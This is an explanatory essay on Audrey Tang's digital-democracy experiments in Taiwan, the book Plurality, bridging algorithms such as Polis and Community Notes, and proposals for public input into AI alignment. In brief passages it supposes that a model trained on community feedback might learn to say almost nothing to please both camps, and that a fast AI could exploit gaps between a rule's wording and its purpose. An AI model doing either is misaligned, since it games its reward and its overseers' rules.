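# Audrey Tang on Plurality and Democratic AI Alignment

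## Tang's experiments with digital democracy in Taiwan, 2014 to 2024

Audrey Tang is a Taiwanese programmer and civic hacker, someone who builds software for public use from outside government. Tang was Taiwan's digital minister from 2016 to 2024 and is now its cyber ambassador. By their own account, Tang left school at 14 to go into business and ten years later was a leading figure among the volunteers behind the programming languages Perl and Haskell. Outside Taiwan, Tang is now known mostly for arguing that the people affected by AI should decide, continuously and in public, how it behaves.

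AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions. A few companies do most of this work today, and Tang wants the public to do much more of it. The case for this depends heavily on the results from Taiwan, where Tang spent a decade trying out ways for large numbers of people to make rules together.

### From the Sunflower Movement to vTaiwan

In March 2014 students and activists occupied Taiwan's legislature to stop a trade agreement with China, and stayed for about three weeks. Tang was among the volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero") who broadcast and documented the occupation. g0v was a community of civic hackers that had become known for rebuilding government websites to make them easier to use. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang recalled that some 20 civil society organisations had agreed on a coherent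 set of demands by the end, which is rare for an occupation.

*The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of the 2024 book *Plurality* by Tang, the economist E. Glen Weyl and others, recounts what happened next. Half a million people marched on 30 March, and a week later the speaker of the legislature accepted the protesters' demand for a review process before any such agreement could pass. The protests, known as the Sunflower Movement, both embarrassed and impressed the government. Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet member, took Tang on as a "reverse mentor", a young outsider who advises a senior official. Volunteers from g0v built a platform called vTaiwan for consulting the public on new laws. An issue on vTaiwan passes through four stages (proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation), partly online and partly in meetings with officials and interested parties.

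Tang explained in a talk that the early version's legitimacy depended on every domestic stakeholder turning up and agreeing, which did not work for the ride-hailing company Uber. So in 2015 the organisers added Polis, an online tool that could take in the views of people who belonged to no organisation.

### How Polis finds agreement

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the platform's developers, describes how Polis works. The organisers post a question and a few opening statements. Each participant then sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add short statements, but there is no reply button. Tang told MIT Technology Review, for *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), that not having one removes much of the motive for trolling.

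The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells are empty because hardly anyone votes on every statement. The software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

The software then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two directions along which the votes differ most. It uses these to place every participant on a flat map, so that people who voted alike sit close together. Those who voted little would bunch up in the middle because their rows consist mostly of averages, so the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements voted on). For example, someone who voted on a quarter of the statements moves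 out to twice the distance.

The software then sorts the people on the map into groups. It tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the tightest and best separated clusters. The display changes only after a new number gives the best result four times in a row.

The last step scores each statement. For every group the software estimates how likely a member is to agree:

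(1 + agree votes in the group) ÷ (2 + all votes in the group)

It then multiplies the results for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 start every group at one half, so a few early votes can't produce a result near 0 or 1. Suppose 100 people have all voted, and the software has found a group of 80 and a group of 20.

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
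| A | 76 agree: 77/82 = 0.94 | 2 agree: 3/22 = 0.14 | 78% | 0.13 |
| B | 56 agree: 57/82 = 0.70 | 14 agree: 15/22 = 0.68 | 70% | 0.47 |

Statement A is more popular, but B wins easily because ideas are ranked by the support they draw from people who usually disagree, not by total support. This is called bridging, and it appears throughout Tang's later work. Tang says a statement "needs to be approved by all the different groups", so the group of 20 counts for as much as the group of 80. This protects the minority but also gives it something close to a veto.

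The score depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it had found two groups of 50 instead, with each statement's supporters spread evenly across both, A would score about 0.59 and B about 0.48, which reverses their ranking even though no votes changed. Research on Polis raises some doubt about how reliable the groups are. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations, about three quarters of which ended with exactly two groups. The software cannot settle on fewer than two, so even a public without real groups will appear to have them. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, it differed from the published number in 42 of 112 conversations, partly because Polis starts each calculation from the previous result, so the course of the conversation affects the outcome. Gelauff does not argue that the recalculated numbers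 are better. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that the mapping method was not designed for agree-or-disagree data.

By Gelauff's figures, the median participant cast 28 votes in a first visit of about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten came back. This is a quick and unusually informative poll. If people in the vTaiwan process weighed arguments at any length, they mostly did so in the meetings.

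### The Uber case

The conversation about Uber is the one that made vTaiwan famous. The organisers asked whether UberX, the company's service with private drivers, needed to follow the same laws as taxis, and voting ran from mid-July to mid-August 2015. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, who worked from the daily vote records, give 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. (A figure of 3,000 participants also circulates. It comes from Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, a news report, and the vote records are the better source.)

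Within days the map showed two camps, for and against Uber. According to MIT Technology Review, participants then began to write statements that could win votes from both camps, on topics such as passenger safety and liability insurance, and ended with seven that nearly everyone supported. Some were hard to object to, such as the call for a fair regulatory regime. Others were more specific, such as requiring private passenger vehicles to be registered and allowing drivers to work for several fleets.

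These points set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August with Uber, taxi operators and ministries. Shareable reported that Uber agreed there to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and to review its insurance with the transport minister. In May 2016 the government promised to ratify the points of consensus. From July, taxis no longer had to be yellow, and high-end services could operate through an app if they did not undercut existing taxis. Moats and Tseng confirm that the Ministry of Transportation revised several clauses of its regulations as a result. The dispute with Uber continued, and fines for its drivers were rising in 2016.

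The exercise changed the law, but it is less certain that Polis discovered a consensus beneath two hostile camps, as the popular account says. Moats and Tseng reconstructed the conversation day by day. The software showed four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two from the third, and the statements turned into plain praise and blame of Uber slightly after the split into two. They suspect that showing people two camps helped to harden the division. They cannot prove it, and their maps leave out negative votes, which may hide some of the hostility. But they found many "anti-Uber" participants who liked the cheap rides and many "pro-Uber" ones who wanted insurance and regulation, so much of the common ground may have been there from the start. The moderators also influenced the result by deleting or rewording many statements and choosing a question that invited a yes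 or no.

### How far vTaiwan reached

According to *Plurality*, vTaiwan had about 200,000 users at its peak, roughly 1% of the population, and held detailed deliberations on 28 issues, 80% of which led to legislative action. In 2018 vTaiwan's website made a similar claim about the 26 cases it had handled by then, but the phrase it used was "decisive government action". Later writers seem to have mistaken the 26 cases for 26 laws. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) credits vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, and Noveck uses the same number in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*. But 80% of 26 is only about 21, and government action doesn't always involve passing a law.

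The government can also start acting on a vTaiwan proposal and then stop. In March 2016 some 450 people used vTaiwan to settle a four-year dispute over online alcohol sales. They proposed that buyers pay only by credit card and collect their orders at convenience stores, where staff could check ages. The government put this into a bill within weeks. Then a new administration took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one was never reintroduced.

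Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government had no duty to listen. Noveck quotes him as later saying that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018. She directs a research centre on participatory government and had admired vTaiwan, so her disappointment carries some weight. In *Plurality*, Tang and their co-writers concede much of this and attribute the decline to the pandemic, the burden on volunteers, the narrow range of topics and the fact that the government did not have to respond.

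The users were not a cross-section of Taiwan either. People chose whether to take part, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that otherwise treats vTaiwan as a model, notes that the demanding process favoured educated people at ease with technology. According to Participedia, a database of participation projects, the recruitment probably missed poorer and less educated people. In December 2019, g0v volunteers described a core group of four to eight people at weekly meetings, most of them around 30 and with university experience (g0v, 2019).

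Tseng (2022) argues in *Algorithmic empowerment* that such platforms should not be judged by their results alone. Tseng, who spent three months inside Tang's office, holds that empowerment lies in a process that lets overlooked people raise concerns and see other points of view. This is a fair point about the purpose of participation, but it is only a limited defence of vTaiwan, given who took part.

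Tang responded to these problems with a second platform, Join, which belongs to the government. Once a petition there passes 5,000 signatures, any agency that has agreed to take part must answer it point by point, though it can still refuse the request. Join covers subjects from hospitals to school hours, and about half the population has used it.

### The trust figures

Tang also credits digital tools with a much larger effect. Tang writes on their website that trust in Taiwan's government rose during their tenure "from single digits to over 70 percent", and that innovations such as a live map of pharmacies' mask supplies drove the rise. Tang dates the low of 9% to 2014 and the high to 2020.

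The 9% low therefore comes two years before Tang took office, under a different president and in the year when half a million people marched against the government. Tang's site cites no survey for either figure. A rise from 9% to 70% means little unless pollsters asked the same question both times, because questions about approval of a president, satisfaction with a cabinet and trust in government can get very different answers.

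Even if the figures are sound, deliberation is unlikely to have caused most of the change. A rise of that size means about six adults in ten changed their answer, while vTaiwan reached one person in a hundred and was fading from 2018. Voters had also replaced the government that was so unpopular in 2014, and by 2020 Taiwan was coming through the pandemic with very few deaths and no lockdowns. The mask map, which civic hackers built on open government data, may well have earned the state some goodwill. But *Plurality* also attributes Taiwan's success against the pandemic to factors unrelated to software, including its being an island, its travel restrictions, and its vice-president's training as an epidemiologist. Tang and their co-writers say in the book that tracing the causal effects of so many projects is beyond its scope. Digital services probably account for some of the rise in trust,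 but two percentages are not enough to determine how much.

### The 2024 assembly on scam advertisements

From 2023 Tang applied these methods to AI through what they call alignment assemblies, in which citizens, often chosen by lot, deliberate on how AI should behave or be governed. Kramer reported in *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy* that Tang's ministry ran pilots that year with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that Tang joined after leaving office. Tang also mentioned two face-to-face workshops on generative AI, in Taipei and Tainan, in a discussion that the ministry published as *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*. Staff were using the transcripts to "constitutionally align" TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model, by turning what citizens had said into written principles for training it.

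The best-known assembly dealt with AI-generated advertisements. In March 2024 Tang saw a fake video on Facebook of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, offering investment advice in Mandarin. It was one of many such advertisements, which were costing people in Taiwan millions of dollars. Tang describes the episode in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, and says the government found it hard to respond because people in Taiwan would not accept regulation of online content.

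The government sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers, asking what should be done. Thousands of people volunteered. From these the organisers drew 447 by lottery, so that the group matched the population in age, education, region and occupation. The 447 met online in 44 rooms of about ten people each, and TAIDE combined the proposals from all the rooms on the same day. By Tang's account three measures came out of it:

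- platforms should label an advertisement as a probable scam unless someone has signed for it;
- platforms should be liable for the losses when people fall for a deepfake they never asked to see;
- the government should slow down the connection to any service that does not comply, until it does.

More than 85% of the assembly agreed. All three measures avoided the content problem by addressing who is advertising and how platforms behave, so none requires an official to judge what an advertisement says. Within months the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act.

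This sample represented the public much better than vTaiwan's participants had. The lottery kept enthusiasts from filling the seats, and the quotas brought in people whom a website for the technically minded would have missed. Participants were still self-selected, because the 200,000 messages drew only a few thousand volunteers, a response rate of a few per cent at most. People who answer a government text message about fraud may be more trusting or more worried about fraud than average, and matching them on age and occupation does not correct for that.

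Tang writes in the AI Frontiers essay that the scam ads "were gone" by 2025. On Tang's own site, the claim is more careful: advertisements that impersonate someone "fell by 94%" on Taiwanese social media. That would be a remarkable fall, but it would still leave about one advertisement in seventeen. Tang gives no starting number there and does not say who counted the advertisements or how. The figure also covers only impersonation ads on social media. Scammers who can no longer buy an advertisement with a famous face may turn to private messages or phone calls, so the total amount people lose to fraud would be a stricter test of the policy.

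If the 94% figure is accurate, it is evidence about the effect of the law, or of the law together with whatever else the platforms changed in the same period. It does not show that the deliberation was necessary, since a ministry could have drafted the same rules itself and, if the legislature had passed them, the number of advertisements would presumably have fallen just as much.

The assembly could have added speed, political cover or better ideas. Speed and cover are hard to judge from the vote in parliament. Tang writes of "unanimous parliamentary support" in the essay and of multiparty support on the site, but either could mean that the citizens' verdict won over doubters or that fraud was so unpopular that few needed persuading. The ideas are easier to check because drafts are dated. If platform liability and the slowing of connections entered the bill only after the 447 citizens proposed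 them, the citizens helped write the law. If the ministry had already prepared those clauses, the citizens approved an existing plan, which is still useful to a government but a smaller contribution.

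## The book Plurality and the case against top-down alignment, 2024 to 2025

*Plurality* contains Tang's general account of why such exercises work and why they should extend to AI. In the chapter *What is ⿻?*, Weyl and Tang define Plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference". They write it with the character ⿻, two overlapping squares, because they picture society as a set of overlapping groups. In their view, a person's identity comes from the particular combination of groups they belong to, such as a family, a trade, a town and perhaps a church. They compare differences between groups to a fuel that can drive progress or explode into conflict, and they want to build digital tools that harness those differences as engines harnessed oil. The Mandarin word *shuwei*, from Tang's old ministerial title, means both "digital" and "plural".

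### Two futures the book rejects

In the chapter *A Widening Gulf*, Weyl and Tang describe two rival visions of the future, whose names they borrow from the video game Civilization VI. Under Technocracy, AI makes goods so cheap that scarcity ends. The gains may go to the few who control the AI, so a universal basic income supports everyone else, and strong central control keeps AI under human command. Weyl and Tang name Sam Altman of OpenAI as a leading advocate. Under Libertarianism, whose central figure is the investor Peter Thiel, cryptography and markets replace politics.

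Weyl and Tang think both camps make the same mistake, which they call "monist atomism". Both camps consider only individuals and society as a whole, disagree about how to divide authority between them, and overlook the groups in between. Weyl and Tang also borrow an image from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who place free societies in a narrow corridor between social collapse and authoritarianism. They argue that social media and cryptocurrency push societies towards collapse while AI and mass surveillance push them towards authoritarianism, narrowing the corridor from both sides.

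The categories are rough. Technocracy covers both Altman, who builds powerful AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is best known for warning about it. The label also makes fear of losing control of AI look like a preference for central planning.

The book's positive claim is that people who differ can produce more together than they would apart. In the chapter *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, Weyl and Tang use the mathematical term supermodularity. If V is the value that a group creates, then for two separate groups A and B:

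V(A and B together) > V(A) + V(B)

Their early example is David Ricardo's 1817 theory of trade, in which two countries gain by specialising even if one is better at making everything, because their relative strengths differ. If that holds generally, capability comes from cooperation as much as from any participant, and a society may gain more from tools that connect people than from a single machine that is smarter than they are.

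As evidence, Weyl and Tang cite the economist Oded Galor, who treats the ability to harness diversity as a basic driver of growth and uses migratory distance from Africa as a proxy for diversity. His work is far from showing that two opposing groups will write a better law by debating online.

The chapter's argument against a single global objective applies more directly to AI. Weyl and Tang argue that any formula for social welfare written in advance will miss things people learn only by dealing with others, so optimising hard for it locks in the early mistakes. They also acknowledge a problem with their own approach. Cooperation tends to reduce the differences it depends on, as global trade has done among local cultures, so a plural society has to keep producing new differences.

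They tried to write the book in the same spirit. Contributors from every continent edited the text through Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code, and earned a community currency that let them help decide which tasks came first. The plan was for contributors to vote on each later proposed change and bet on the result. Anyone may reuse the text freely, and Weyl and Tang take no royalties.

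### Quadratic voting and its weak point

One of the book's mechanisms is quadratic voting, which Weyl helped to invent. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting* describes a form in which each voter gets a budget of "voice credits" to spread over several questions, and casting n votes on one question uses n² credits. Someone with 99 credits who casts nine votes for one project uses 81. The remaining 18 are enough for four votes on a second project, which use 16 credits and leave two.

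Making n votes cost n² credits lets the total reflect how strongly people feel as well as how many they are. Suppose a voter thinks each extra vote on a project is worth w credits that they could use elsewhere. They do best by maximising wn − n², which gives n = w/2, so a voter who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If every vote cost one credit, they would do best to put their whole budget on a single favourite.

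Taiwan uses quadratic voting to pick winners in its Presidential Hackathon, an annual civic technology contest, according to *quadratic voting*, a guide from Gitcoin, which funds crypto projects. Weyl and Tang report in the chapter *⿻ Voting* that Colorado's legislature has used the method to set spending priorities.

Quadratic voting is vulnerable to collusion. Suppose nine voters have 81 credits each, and each favours a different project. Acting alone, each buys nine votes for their favourite. If they secretly agree to put nine credits on each of the nine projects, every voter buys three votes per project, and every project gets 27. They have tripled their influence without spending more credits. One person with nine fake accounts could do the same. Weyl and Tang concede that the rule is optimal only when voters are completely uncoordinated.

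They propose to discount votes from people who are connected to one another. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and contributed to the book, gives the most detailed version in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024). He gives one vote to every pair of voters and splits it among the issues on which the two agree. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie would beat David and Eve three to two on one issue under ordinary voting. But the three agree on almost everything, so their pairs' votes are split among several issues and together add only 11/12 of a vote to this one. David and Eve agree on nothing else, so their pair adds a whole vote and they win.

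This makes fake accounts less useful, because accounts under one owner agree on everything, but it doesn't remove the incentive to create them. Buterin notes that in the funding version an attacker's takings still grow with the square of the number of accounts, and he calls the ideal mechanism an open problem. The discount may also be unfair, because the software detects that people vote alike but not why. Members of a small religious community may agree on most things because they share a way of life, and the discount would treat them much like a group of fake accounts.

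### What reviewers made of the book

Buterin, a friendly critic, finds that "the Plurality vibe" covers ideas that people could accept or reject separately. For example, someone could believe that voting systems should account for social ties and still think that great works come from a single author. He replies to this objection that nineteenth-century liberalism was also a mixture of ideas.

He also says Plurality lacks any notion that some ideas are better than others, not just different, and suggests adding prediction markets, which reward people for being right.

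 Prediction markets can show who forecast an inflation rate correctly, but they can't show whose values are better.

Buterin's third worry is that if technology grows explosively, small leads will become overwhelming and whoever is ahead can ignore everyone else. He replies on the book's behalf that shared ownership and public funding could spread the gains, though that works only if the institutions for it exist before anyone gets that far ahead.

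In an older dispute about expertise, Weyl answered the blogger Scott Alexander's examples of successful technocracy by pointing to Taiwan's pandemic record and Tang's part in it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*. The example also supports Alexander's side, since Taiwan's vice-president at the time was an epidemiologist.

Politicians elsewhere have taken up the ideas. In Japan, the engineer Takahiro Anno used online tools of this kind to revise his platform when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, and he won a seat in the upper house the following year. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California launched Engaged California, an online deliberation programme that drew on Taiwan's example and took recovery from the Los Angeles fires as its first topic.

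### "AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down"

In a November 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Tang directs the book's argument at AI companies, starting from the premise that values depend on context. For example, a model that prioritizes free expression may also be easier to use for fraud, and societies will resolve that conflict differently. Tang supports this with a chart from the study *Which Humans?*, in which GPT's answers to questions about values match people's answers less closely the more their culture differs from that of the United States.

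Tang's next premise is that a few companies now define what "aligned" means. They choose the training data and set the objectives. They publish general principles but interpret and enforce them in private. Tang cites social media companies as a precedent. They also tried to govern billions of people from the centre, and Facebook failed to stop the military-run disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar. Tang concludes that the people affected must help steer AI, and calls the missing quality "attentiveness", a term from care ethics.

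The premise about the companies is hard to dispute. The chart shows a real bias, though a company could reduce it by hiring local experts without giving anyone a vote. The Myanmar example is the weakest step in the argument. Facebook had very few moderators who could read Burmese, so neglect may have contributed as much to the failure as centralisation did. And where most of the population is hostile to a minority, a system that looks for agreement among the majority's factions may not protect that minority either.

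Tang proposes three remedies. Companies should publish model specifications (plain-language rules for how a model should behave) and keep a public record of each change. Some prototypes also cite the relevant clause when they answer, so that outsiders can check their behaviour against the specification. Governments should require data portability, which lets people take their data and contacts to a competitor, as Utah's Digital Choice Act does for social media. Communities should have assistants tuned to their own history, dialect and norms.

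Of these, only the community assistants let people decide anything. A published specification lets people see the rules, and portability lets them leave.

### How Community Notes works

The essay's model case is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) set out the basic method in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title. The software tries to predict each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful:

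predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the overall average, and i(rater) measures how generous a rater is. The two f values place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from the ratings alone. When both have the same sign, the rater tends to like the note because it suits their side. The remaining term, i(note), measures the note's general helpfulness. The software fits all these numbers at the same time and penalises large i values more heavily than large f values, so it credits a note with general helpfulness only when viewpoint can't explain its popularity.

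Suppose μ is 0.20, all raters are equally generous, the two sides are at +1 and −1, and 90 per cent of the raters are on the + side.

| Note | i(note) | f(note) | Rating from + side | Rating from − side | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Bridging | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The partisan note has the higher average rating, but the basic method publishes a note when i(note) reaches about 0.40, so only the bridging note appears. Unlike Polis, the method doesn't have to sort people into groups, so it avoids the problem of where to divide them. But it reduces every disagreement to one scale, a limitation that Weyl and Tang point out.

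The notes are effective once they appear, but they often appear late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared on a post. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only a little more than a tenth, because most of the spreading had already happened. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no significant drop in overall engagement with misleading posts, and they also attribute this to the delay. Most proposed notes never appear. Some of the delay is inherent in the method, because it takes time for opponents to agree on a note.

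### Training a model on community feedback

Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) would apply the same idea to training a language model. In ordinary training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to score well with that predictor. Where raters disagree, the predictor tends to learn what the majority prefers. With RLCF, the developer rewards answers that people with opposing views rate as reasonable. The reward could be a score like i(note) above.

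Tang's essay gives no results for RLCF. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it to write notes. Models draft the notes, people rate them, and the ratings train the models. The best experimental support comes from a similar method, tested in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). One model drafted group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

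So a model can learn to write for people who disagree with each other. It is much less clear whether this is a good way to train a general assistant, because an answer that both camps like can still be wrong. A model might also learn to say very little, as the safest way to please both.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the fullest early test of public input into a model's values. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The participants used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and, after 30 votes, could propose their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

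Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers ranked these by Polis's bridging score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. They merged duplicates and reworded each rule as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Then they trained two models that differed only in whether they used the Public or the Standard constitution.

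About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0 | 22 |

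The Public model showed less social bias than the Standard model in all nine categories of a standard test, with no loss of ability. Raters preferred the Standard model on harmlessness by 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was barely statistically significant.

Surprisingly, the Public model's answers to opinion surveys matched Americans' views less well than the Standard model's did, by two to three points across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion, which would fit the public's request for an impartial chatbot.

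Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and they left it to the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do that, a reason that does not apply to an agent with access to email.

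*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the results but objects that the process amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority". This objection is only partly fair. With two opinion groups, a rule's score is the product of the levels of agreement in each. The cut-off was 0.723, so each group had to support a rule by at least 72%. But a minority too small to form its own group on the map had no such protection.

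Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from this work into the constitution for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people worldwide on its model specification and changed some passages. Both companies ran the consultation themselves and kept the final decision, which falls well short of the continuous public control Tang wants.

### Does alignment need to be democratic?

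Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what would justify letting the public decide rather than experts in ethics. They also point out that constitutional AI and training from human feedback are ways to put values into a model, regardless of who chose the values. The same is true of RLCF, which is democratic only if the right people do the rating.

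One possible justification for public participation is that it gives better results. People may know their own interests better than experts do, though they sometimes seem to vote against those interests. Another argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 voters each have a 55% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and this rises towards 100% as the group grows. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, the majority is right just 16% of the time. Real voters also influence one another, so their judgments aren't independent. And the theorem assumes that there is a right answer, which makes it an awkward argument for people who defend democracy because nobody can be sure what the right answer is.

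The other justification is that a company which sets a model's values may be coercing its users. Steingrüber and Baum find this argument stronger than the claim that the company holds illegitimate authority over users, but they list four things its defenders must show: that alignment can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that rule by experts could not avoid it. In their example, an assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces nobody if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop. They also doubt that people who disagree deeply could agree on enough rules to govern a model, and they ask what justifies the voting rules themselves. They favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input, with safeguards against monopoly.

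This is a problem for Tang, because data portability would make switching easier and so weaken the case for a public vote. Tang has a good reply in the essay's own examples, which include AI that grades exams and screens welfare applications. An applicant doesn't choose that system and can't switch to another, so the argument from coercion is much stronger there than for a chatbot with a dozen competitors.

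The same distinction helps answer whether a method that settled a national policy can govern a general model. The assembly on scam advertisements had one problem to solve, and a legislature could turn its answer into law for the same population its members represented. A general model is used in millions of situations in many countries, and no legislature represents all its users. Ninety-five agreed ideas leave most of its behaviour undecided, because the hard cases arise when principles conflict. An assembly could reasonably decide how a welfare agency's AI should treat an incomplete application, or when a school's AI tutor should alert a parent. For a general model, it could settle particular disputed defaults, but the company would still have to interpret them everywhere else.

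## Care ethics and the 6-Pack of Care, 2025 to 2026

An assembly can settle a disputed question, but someone also has to notice and correct an AI system's day-to-day failures. Since 2025 Tang has worked on this problem with Caroline Green, director of research at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They start from care ethics, a moral theory based on relationships and needs rather than rules or total outcomes.

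In 1990 Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto divided care into four phases. Someone notices a need ("caring about"), accepts responsibility for it ("taking care of"), does the work ("care-giving") and learns from the recipient whether it helped ("care-receiving"). The virtues of these phases are, in order, attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. A nurse who changes a dressing well but never asks whether it hurts shows competence without responsiveness. Tronto, a political theorist, later added a fifth phase, "caring with", and its virtue, solidarity. In this phase, citizens share the work of care on fair terms.

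In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green turn these five virtues into design principles for AI and add a sixth, symbiosis, to keep each system small and temporary. They credit Aimee van Wynsberghe with using the four phases as a framework for designing care robots in 2013. They consider any of their own principles "decoration" unless it changes who can object, who must answer, what gets logged or what happens after a failure.

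### The argument from speed

In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a 2025 talk at Google DeepMind, Tang expects AI to become a thousand or even ten thousand times faster than people. Tang argues that the two best-known kinds of moral theory work poorly at that speed. Consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes, so it needs someone who can predict and oversee those outcomes, but nobody could step in before the damage spread. Deontology judges actions by duties and rules. It needs an interpreter who reads the rules in good faith and on a roughly equal footing with everyone else, and a far faster interpreter could exploit the gap between a rule's wording and its purpose.

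The speed of AI is a real difficulty for consequentialists, who may be too slow to intervene, but care ethics shares it, because people need time to find out whether care has helped and to complain if it hasn't. Tang and Green allow 48 hours to answer an urgent appeal. In that time, a system ten thousand times faster than a person would do about 55 years' worth of human work.

In the FAQ on Civic AI's website, Tang and Green propose a solution with two lanes. Citizens set the limits slowly, and the system acts quickly within them and stops automatically if it breaches one. This is sensible, but limits set in advance are rules, and the fast system still has to interpret them. A consequentialist who could not predict outcomes would also choose tight limits, small trials and reversible decisions. So the argument from speed is a good reason to restrict fast systems, but it doesn't favour care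 ethics over its rivals.

The FAQ contains a better argument, which does not depend on speed. Tang and Green argue that people are entitled to a say in decisions that affect their lives, whether or not their input improves the decisions. Many deontologists would agree. The entitlement would remain even if an AI could correct errors, combine information and hand over power more reliably than any election, whereas if democracy mattered only for its results, that AI should replace it. Care ethics adds a practical habit of asking the person who received help whether it worked.

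### The six principles in one flood

Tang and Green explain the principles through an invented story about a "flood-bot" that pays out a city's relief money after a flood. The story can show how the principles fit together, but because it is fictional, it can't show how well they would work.

Attentiveness means finding out what the people closest to a problem can see that the institution can't. A city might use Polis or an assembly to do this. In the story, an assembly asks the city to accept several kinds of proof of residence. A fair measure of success would be whether the exercise uncovered needs missing from official records and reached every affected group.

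Civic AI's page on the responsibility principle requires a public "engagement contract", one page long if possible, that names an accountable person and sets out the system's purpose, its limits, the conditions for pausing it and the compensation for mistakes. The team must also adopt the assembly's proposals or explain why not. The flood-bot's team accepts utility bills, employers' letters and neighbours' statements. It rejects bank statements because they might exclude people, and offers a sworn statement instead. That reason is odd, since accepting one more kind of proof excludes nobody, and it shows that a duty to explain is useful only if someone can challenge a poor explanation.

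The contract requires a decision on claims for lost livelihoods within 48 hours and a pause if denials pass 25% in any district. In a district of night-shift workers, denials reach 31% in a day. Elena, who has no paper lease, is among those rejected. The oversight board pauses the bot and withdraws the rule, and the city compensates people whose claims were wrongly denied with money it set aside beforehand. Success means keeping promises on time and either adopting proposals or explaining why not, and the supplier's pay depends on both.

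A trigger like this needs careful design because chance alone can set it off. Suppose ten districts each submit 20 claims a day, and the bot rightly denies 15% of claims on average. Each district's denial rate will exceed 25% about one day in fifteen, so at least one of the ten will exceed it about every other day. Requiring a minimum number of claims would prevent most of these false alarms.

Competence means proving that a system works before relying on it. Civic AI's page on competence describes a new rule that waives medical receipts. For a week, the bot only records what it would have done under the rule. It then applies the rule to 10% of livelihood claims, and returns to the old rule if appeals exceed 15%. Each denial comes with a record of the rule applied, the sources used, and how uncertain the bot was. Independent auditors check all this against the contract.

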